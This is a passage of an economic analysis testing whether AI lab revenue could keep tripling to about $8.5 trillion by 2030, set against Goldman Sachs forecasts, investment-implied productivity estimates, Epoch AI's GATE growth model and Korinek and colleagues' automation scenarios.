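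Goldman has changed this timetable very little. Goldman Sachs' *China’s advances could boost AI impact on global GDP* still forecasts that the effect will appear in American productivity figures in 2027 and peak in the early 2030s, although Briggs thought cheap Chinese models might speed up adoption. Goldman Sachs' *What Is the US Economy’s Potential Growth Rate?* (2025) forecasts productivity growth of 1.7% a year through 2029 and 1.9% in the early 2030s. Overall growth would then reach 2.3% in the early 2030s, perhaps slightly sooner than in the 2023 forecast, which predicted that rate by 2034. Goldman's estimate of the eventual gain has not changed. Edwards (2026), in *‘Humans could go the way of horses’*, reports that in January the bank still assumed that AI could automate 25% of working hours and raise productivity by 15%.

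### What the revenue trend would require

Seven percent of today's world GDP of about $117 trillion is $8.2 trillion, almost the same as the trend figure for 2030. For revenue to keep tripling, the whole ten-year gain would have to arrive within four years and nearly all of it would have to go to the labs. Even with the larger world GDP expected by then, the labs would need 85% of the gain. If AI sellers captured 10% of the full gain, they would receive only about $1 trillion.

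Revenue could be higher if AI mostly replaced people. Employers would pay about $14 trillion in wages in 2030 for the 18% of world work that Goldman counts as exposed to AI, assuming labour's share of costs is 53.5%, as in Acemoglu's model (own calculation). That is more than the $8.5 trillion of revenue implied by the trend, so Goldman's exposure figures don't rule the trend out. But for revenue to follow the trend, AI would have to take over more than 60% of that work by 2030, at a price close to the full wage.

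Goldman expects much less replacement than that. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that Briggs estimated in October that AI would displace up to 9% of workers, after earlier estimates of 6% to 7%. Even if AI displaced 9% of workers in every country, their wages would total about $7 trillion in 2030 (own calculation). Briggs also expects the displacement to take about a decade.

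Automation might not be gradual, though. Briggs found that companies have done most of their automating in downturns, when they are cutting costs anyway. The share of Americans in routine jobs held steady in good years, fell in each of several recessions from the early 1980s to 2020, and did not recover afterwards. A recession before 2030 could therefore bring forward some of the labs' revenue from replacing workers, although it would presumably also end a lot of experimental spending on AI.

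### Capital revenue

In October 2025, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman estimated that AI's productivity gains in the United States would bring the owners of capital income worth $8 trillion in present value, with a plausible range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion, as Edwards (2025) reports in *Don't fear the AI bubble*. They concluded that total AI investment was not too large, although it was less clear which companies would benefit.

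The $8 trillion is a present value, the sum today that is worth as much as a stream of future income. Money that arrives later counts for less because an investor could invest a smaller sum now and have the same amount by then. At a yearly return of 8%, for example, $100 in ten years is worth $46 today. At that rate, a present value of $8 trillion could represent $640 billion a year forever (own calculation). The figure is close to the $8.5 trillion trend only by coincidence, since the trend is revenue in a single year.

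Capital revenue also differs from lab revenue. It includes income for chip makers, data-centre owners and any company whose profits rise because it uses AI. It leaves out wages, which labs pay from their revenue.

Goldman's Dominic Wilson and Vickie Chang used the same figure in November 2025 as a limit on what AI companies can earn together. They calculated that companies involved in AI or close to it had gained over $19 trillion in value since ChatGPT's release (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Goldman says the stock market has already priced in the AI boom*), which was at the top of the range for capital revenue. Chip companies and private model developers alone gained over $8 trillion.

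Wilson and Chang warn of a "fallacy of aggregation". Investors may value each company as a future winner, even though the companies are partly competing for the same income. They also warn that competition tends to erode early profits. The aggregation problem also applies to revenue forecasts, because OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals cannot all meet their targets if those targets depend on winning the same customers.

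Their limit is less strict than it looks because it covers gains in the United States, while many of these companies sell worldwide. It also assumes that AI raises productivity by about 15%, so someone who expects a much larger gain would calculate a higher limit and could consider the same share prices cheap.

### What Goldman has measured so far

In March 2026, Goldman economist Ronnie Walker found no meaningful relationship between AI adoption and productivity across the economy (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). However, companies that had measured the effect on particular tasks reported a median productivity gain of around 30%, mainly in customer support and software development.

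These gains probably overstate AI's typical effect, because only 10% of S&P 500 companies quantify the effect for any specific use, and a company with a disappointing result has little reason to publish it. Only 1% quantify the effect on earnings. Still, 30% is close to the 27% labour saving that Acemoglu took from early experiments. Optimists and sceptics seem to agree roughly on how much AI saves where it works, but disagree about how much work it will apply to.

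AI investment has not added much to measured growth either, partly because America imports much of the equipment. Hatzius said that AI had contributed "basically zero" to the American economy in 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *AI contributed 'basically zero' to the US economy last year*. Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (September 2026) estimates that AI investment currently adds a net of about 0.1 percentage points to growth. These figures are for spending on building AI, so they are of little use in predicting how productive its users will become.

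In March, the link between AI and the labour market was not statistically significant. By October, Goldman had found that American service industries where more firms use AI had significantly slower employment growth and higher unemployment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*). This is only a correlation, but we would expect it if AI were starting to replace workers before it raised measured productivity. In that case, AI lab revenue could grow faster than the productivity figures suggest.

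Lichtenberg contrasts this with the view of Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who sees no financial benefit outside the technology industry. Slok says most large companies have begun to treat AI usage as a cost to control, while start-ups backed by venture capital keep spending more. If he is right, a growing share of the labs' revenue comes from customers who are spending investors' money. Hatzius still expects AI to raise productivity and profits.

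### Working backwards from investment

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, get much larger numbers than Goldman by estimating how productive AI would have to be for technology companies' spending to break even.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022. Wachter and Wachter expect them to invest $2,452 billion in total from 2024 to 2027. They assume that a quarter of AI equipment wears out each year, so $155 billion was just enough to maintain a stock of $620 billion. In their model, if AI becomes *m* times as productive, companies want *m* times as much equipment. They have to build up to that level in the first year and then replace a quarter of it in each of the next three. Matching this to the total investment gives

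*m* = (2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 ≈ 2.7.

If AI had become less than 2.7 times as productive, the investment would lose money. Wachter and Wachter then suppose that another jump of the same size has a 50% chance of happening in 2029 and again in 2030. The last column of the table shows their figure for the AI sector's initial output, about $870 billion a year, multiplied by the jumps in each scenario (own calculation).

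| Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP | AI share of output | AI sector output a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5.4% | 8.0% | $2.3 trillion |
| One | 50% | 19.7% | 19.0% | $6.3 trillion |
| Two | 25% | 58.2% | 38.7% | $17 trillion |

The paper's introduction puts the highest figure for extra GDP at about 40 points, but its abstract, tables and conclusion put it at 58. The 58 fits the other results, because a sector that starts at 3.1% of output and adds 58.2% to GDP ends up with 38.7% of the total, as in the table. But the companies would need time to build the equipment. If they close a third of the gap each year, as the paper assumes elsewhere, extra GDP would be about 41% in 2030 and would reach 58% only later (own calculation). The lower figure may therefore be better for 2030.

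On these numbers, lab revenue of $8.5 trillion would exceed the whole AI sector's output unless both further jumps happened. The comparison is rough because the sector includes the five companies' other business, such as Amazon's warehouses, and the labs' revenue includes money they pass on to suppliers.

Only the first row comes from investment data. Wachter and Wachter assumed the 50% probabilities to represent maximum uncertainty. Even the first row gives eight times the gain in Goldman's path for 2030, and about three-quarters of the $2,452 billion it uses was still planned or estimated spending for 2026 and 2027 when the paper came out in June. The paper also compares the companies' worldwide investment with American GDP. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) estimates that only $581 billion of this year's AI investment is in the United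 States.

The main objection is that investors may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that their method shows what managers believe about AI's productivity, and that managers can all be too optimistic at once, as they were about fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Companies may also overinvest because each hopes to win most of the market, which is Wilson and Chang's fallacy of aggregation. Wachter and Wachter reply that the implied jump is large even if each company expects to be the only survivor, ranging from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. This reply addresses competition between the five companies, but they could still all be making the same mistake.

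Investment is also poor independent evidence about lab revenue, because some of it depends on the labs' own plans. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on its commitments to supply computing capacity to OpenAI and Anthropic. The labs can pay for that capacity only if their revenue keeps growing quickly or investors keep funding them. If growth slowed, Amazon would have reason to build less, and the same method would imply a smaller productivity gain.

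## Epoch AI's GATE model and the case for explosive growth

Acemoglu and Goldman Sachs mostly count what AI saves on work that people already do. Epoch AI instead asked what would happen if AI could supply labour in ever larger quantities. In its GATE model (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), world output can grow by more than 20% a year. Lab revenue of $8.5 trillion would be unremarkable in such an economy, but GATE's builders do not believe the dates it produces.

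### Labour that firms can build

Firms can buy more machines quickly, but the number of people available to run them grows slowly, which limits how fast an economy can expand. If AI could do human work, firms could add labour by buying chips. In an economy where labour earns 65% of income, doubling the labour supply would raise output by about 57% with the same machines, and doubling the machines as well would double output (own calculation). Firms could then spend some of the extra output on more chips, which would supply more labour.

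Economists call growth explosive if world output rises by more than 30% a year. Whether that happens depends largely on the work AI can't do, because essential tasks that still need people could limit growth in the rest of the economy.

### From investment to output

*GATE* (2025), the technical paper on the model, describes a loop with four steps:

1. Investment buys chips and pays for research into better chips and algorithms. Effective compute is the resulting computing power, adjusted upwards for better algorithms.
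2. Effective compute determines the share of tasks that AI can do. Above a threshold, each tenfold increase adds the same share of tasks, until AI can do all of them.
3. Chips that are not busy training new models run "digital workers", which do the automated tasks and raise output.
4. Society consumes part of the output and invests the rest, which starts the loop again.

With the default settings, output is

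*Y* = *A* × *T*^0.65 × *K*^0.35

where *K* is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, *A* is a constant level of technology and *T* is total labour. *T* combines the labour on every task, human and digital:

*T* = (∫ *Tᵢ*^ρ d*i*)^(1/ρ)

Here *Tᵢ* is the labour on task *i*, and the integral sums over all tasks. The substitution parameter ρ sets how much a shortage of labour on one task holds back the others. Suppose AI can design a house in seconds but people still have to build it. The extra designs still raise output a good deal if ρ is just below zero, but output depends almost entirely on the builders if ρ is far below zero.

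GATE's default is −0.65, the midpoint of a range from earlier research on how easily the whole economy substitutes one input for another, so it is only indirect evidence about substitution between tasks. The table shows the most that output could rise if AI labour on the automated tasks were unlimited and firms had not yet added ordinary capital (own calculation).

| Tasks automated | Default (ρ = −0.65) | Strongest bottlenecks GATE allows (ρ = −5) | Default, but displaced workers cannot change tasks |
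|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 4% | 5% |
| 30% | 80% | 32% | 43% |
| 50% | 214% | 72% | 100% |

Even with the strongest bottlenecks, automating 30% of tasks could raise output by a third, because the workers who did those tasks can help with the rest. The gain in the first row is also well above the 2.5% that Acemoglu's formula gives if AI makes 4.6% of tasks free, because firms in GATE can do far more of whatever becomes cheap.

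### Growth above 20%, and the frictions

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that in the default simulation, growth passes 20% a year when AI has automated only about 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires automating 50% to 70% of tasks. The table helps explain the first result. An 80% rise in output is growth of about 22% a year over three years but only 6% a year over ten (own calculation), so the result depends on automation arriving quickly.

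Explosive growth arrives quickly in GATE because investment in AI is enormous. The model has a single planner who knows how AI will develop and chooses investment to maximise people's consumption over the long run. For 2025, the planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI, about a quarter of world output. Goldman Sachs expects actual AI investment to be a little over $1 trillion in 2026.

Potlogea and Ho tried to slow the model's growth by adding three frictions. AI developers undervalue research because other firms share the benefits, investors see a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three, growth is still 12% a year at 40% automation, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their twentieth-century peak, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

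The default timetable has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which they call "far too aggressive to be plausible". Epoch AI says in its guide to the model that the results are not its forecasts and that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns.

The investment figure is the best evidence that the calibration is off. Adding the undervalued-research friction barely changes it, and adding investor uncertainty lowers it only to about 15% of world output. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that American investment in computing infrastructure was 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, after doubling during the AI boom. Potlogea and Ho suggest that actual investment may be lower than the model predicts because investors fear regulation or high taxes, underrate unfamiliar possibilities, or know something the model leaves out. They still take the gap as some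 evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

That inference seems weak. A model that misses today's investment by a factor of about twenty is poor evidence that investors are mistaken. The error also affects the growth results, because the planner's spending pays for the digital workers that produce the growth. The claim that 30% automation could have large effects is better supported than the claim that such automation is close.

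### The world wage bill as a revenue limit

If AI could do all human work, employers could save at most what they now pay people. Potlogea and Ho put labour compensation worldwide at about $50 trillion a year. The $8.5 trillion trend figure is 17% of that, well below the limit that GATE's assumptions imply.

The wage bill is only a loose limit. If competition pushed the price of AI down to a tenth of a human wage, AI could do every job in today's economy and its sellers would earn only $5 trillion. But the limit would rise if the economy grew explosively, because AI would also do work that nobody does now. If world GDP grew by 20% a year from today's $117 trillion, it would reach about $240 trillion in four years, and $8.5 trillion would be only 3.5% of it (own calculation).

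GATE cannot narrow this down because it has no prices, wages or competing firms. *GATE* describes its planner as a reasonable guide to the future if the important markets are competitive. In competitive markets, most of the gain would go to customers through lower prices, or to chip owners if chips remained scarce. Scarce chips would not necessarily reduce lab revenue, because revenue includes the money labs pay their suppliers. Labs would lose that revenue if customers ran freely available models on chips rented from someone else.

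If OpenAI and Anthropic kept their present share of the generative AI market, a little over half, combined revenue of $8.5 trillion would imply total AI spending of roughly $16 trillion, or a third of today's world wage bill (own calculation). But according to Epoch AI, these two and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, so other companies have a lot of capacity they could use to compete.

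### Objections to GATE

Some economists think bottlenecks are much stronger than GATE assumes. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* discusses a paper by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who argue that "weak links" in production will hold AI back. They find that output is about 4% higher by 2040, and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. The table above shows that strong bottlenecks alone would not give such a low figure if AI could supply unlimited labour for 30% of tasks. AI would also have to take over work slowly, or be less productive at it.

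GATE is most open to criticism for the pace of growth it predicts. It includes no delay for firms to reorganise around AI, and it treats a digital worker as a perfect substitute for a person on any automated task, including physical tasks that would need a robot. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge both omissions. They also accept that sellers with market power might supply less AI labour at a higher price, which would slow growth but could well increase the sellers' revenue.

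The economist Ben Golub praised the model in a review for Epoch AI and recommended publication. His main concern was that the model holds ρ fixed. AI that does routine work can make experienced staff more valuable at first, and later replace or even supervise them. This shift would also affect revenue, because employers would pay for assistance at first and could later pay up to a full wage. Golub also wanted more discussion of new tasks for people, such as taking part in trials of AI-developed drugs. He doubted that society necessarily underinvests in AI research, since companies ignore the harm it might do and may overspend in a race for monopoly profits.

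Potlogea and Ho reply that some critics think GATE predicts too much growth and others think it predicts too little. It could predict too little because it leaves out AI's effect on science and technology outside computing and does not allow AI to improve itself very rapidly without more chips. They also worry that anyone who keeps adding bottlenecks until growth looks normal is fitting the model to the answer they want.

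That warning is fair, but robots and slow adoption are hardly arbitrary additions. Slow adoption holds back growth immediately, whereas most scientific discoveries take years to affect output. GATE omits both, so it is more likely to overestimate growth by 2030 than to underestimate it. Potlogea and Ho's own conclusion is much more modest than the simulations. They object to people who are nearly certain that growth will, or won't, exceed 30% at some point this century.

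### How much could happen by 2030

In a September 2026 paper for Anthropic, Korinek and colleagues used one model of the American economy to produce three quite different scenarios. Jones, who wrote the "weak links" paper with Tonetti, is a co-author. Anthropic sells AI and could benefit if people expected AI to have large effects, but the paper gives no probabilities for the scenarios and says none can yet be ruled out.

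All three scenarios start in mid-2026, with people using AI for 1.4% of the economy's work. The last two rows of the table are this report's own calculations, which apply the American results to a world economy of $143 trillion.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can help with or do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work where AI is in use | 20% | 40% | 60% |
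| Productivity gain where AI is in use | 35% | 57% | 120% |
| Share of AI use that replaces people | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Extra US GDP | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| US growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Extra TFP | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| World revenue ceiling if AI only assists | $1.0 trillion | $4.4 trillion | $19 trillion |
| World spending on work that AI takes over | $1.5 trillion | $6.8 trillion | $22 trillion |

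The scenarios differ mainly in the share of work AI does (the first row multiplied by the second), which is 4%, 12% or 30%. Growth in GATE passes 20% when AI does about the same share of work as in the extreme scenario, and the two models assume bottlenecks of similar strength. Growth of 2.4% or 15.4% is therefore possible with the same view of bottlenecks, depending on how quickly AI improves and spreads. Faster science contributes very little by 2030, raising the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.6% even in the extreme scenario.

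Korinek and colleagues match the modest scenario to Acemoglu's estimate, the substantial one to forecasts like Goldman Sachs', and the extreme one to work on explosive growth, including GATE. The sizes of the gains match, but Acemoglu and Goldman both expect part of the gain to come after 2030, so their timing implies a smaller gain by 2030 than the matching scenarios show.

The spending row is more useful for estimating revenue, because at least half of AI use in each scenario replaces people. The row comes from applying the paper's equations to the work that AI takes over. That work becomes cheaper, but firms buy more of it, so they spend about as much on it as they used to pay in wages. If lab revenue tripled every year, it would be about $4.4 trillion at the start of 2030. This would be three times the spending in the modest scenario, 65% of the spending in the substantial scenario and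 20% in the extreme one.

These spending figures are probably too high. The same calculation for mid-2026 gives $0.4 trillion to $0.7 trillion, depending on the scenario, but the generative AI market was worth nearly $0.2 trillion in August. This may be partly because other countries use AI less than the United States does, or because AI is cheaper than the model assumes. If actual spending stayed below the model's by the same proportion, it would be about $0.7 trillion, $2.2 trillion or $6.2 trillion at the start of 2030 (own calculation).

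Lab revenue could then reach $4.4 trillion only in the extreme scenario, and only if the labs received about 70% of all the spending. In that scenario, American unemployment is nearly 12%, and employment in management, professional, sales and office jobs has fallen by more than a fifth. If revenue keeps tripling until 2030, the effects should be visible in the labour market well before then.

### Whether revenue near 10% of world GDP requires AI that can do most work

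Ten percent of world GDP in 2030 would be about $14 trillion. Some AI forecasters argue that a lab could earn that much only if its AI could do most human work. They reason that customers in nearly every industry would have to depend on the AI, and that lacking any major skill would shut it out of some industries.

Others reply that the world already spends trillions of dollars on engineering, medicine and law. A system that was excellent in a few such fields and useless in others might earn as much, especially if firms had another decade to adopt it. This reply is much stronger for 2040 than for 2030, because four years is little time to build products around a limited system and persuade industries to change how they work.

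Another objection is that using the revenue trend to predict powerful AI is circular. If revenue can reach $14 trillion only after AI can do most work, anyone who doubts that AI will be able to do so should also doubt that the trend will continue. The objection seems right about the extrapolated part of the trend, but the revenue customers have already paid is still evidence of how useful AI has become.

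How much work AI would have to do to bring in $14 trillion of revenue depends on its price. If the world wage bill grows in line with GDP, it will reach about $60 trillion by 2030. If employers saved 27% of the wages for the work AI replaced, after paying for the AI, it would have to replace about a third of all paid work. If they saved 50%, it would have to replace nearly half. Firms will not use AI for everything it can do, and even in the extreme scenario they use it for only 60%. At that rate, AI would have to be capable of about 54% of all work in the first case and 79% in the second (own calculation).

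AI would therefore need to be capable of roughly "most human work" for revenue to reach 10% of world GDP by 2030. Management, professional, sales and office jobs make up 62% of American employment and probably less elsewhere, so AI would need to be able to do nearly all of that work, or a good deal of physical work as well. To reach the $8.5 trillion trend figure with a 27% saving, AI would need to be capable of only about a third of all work.
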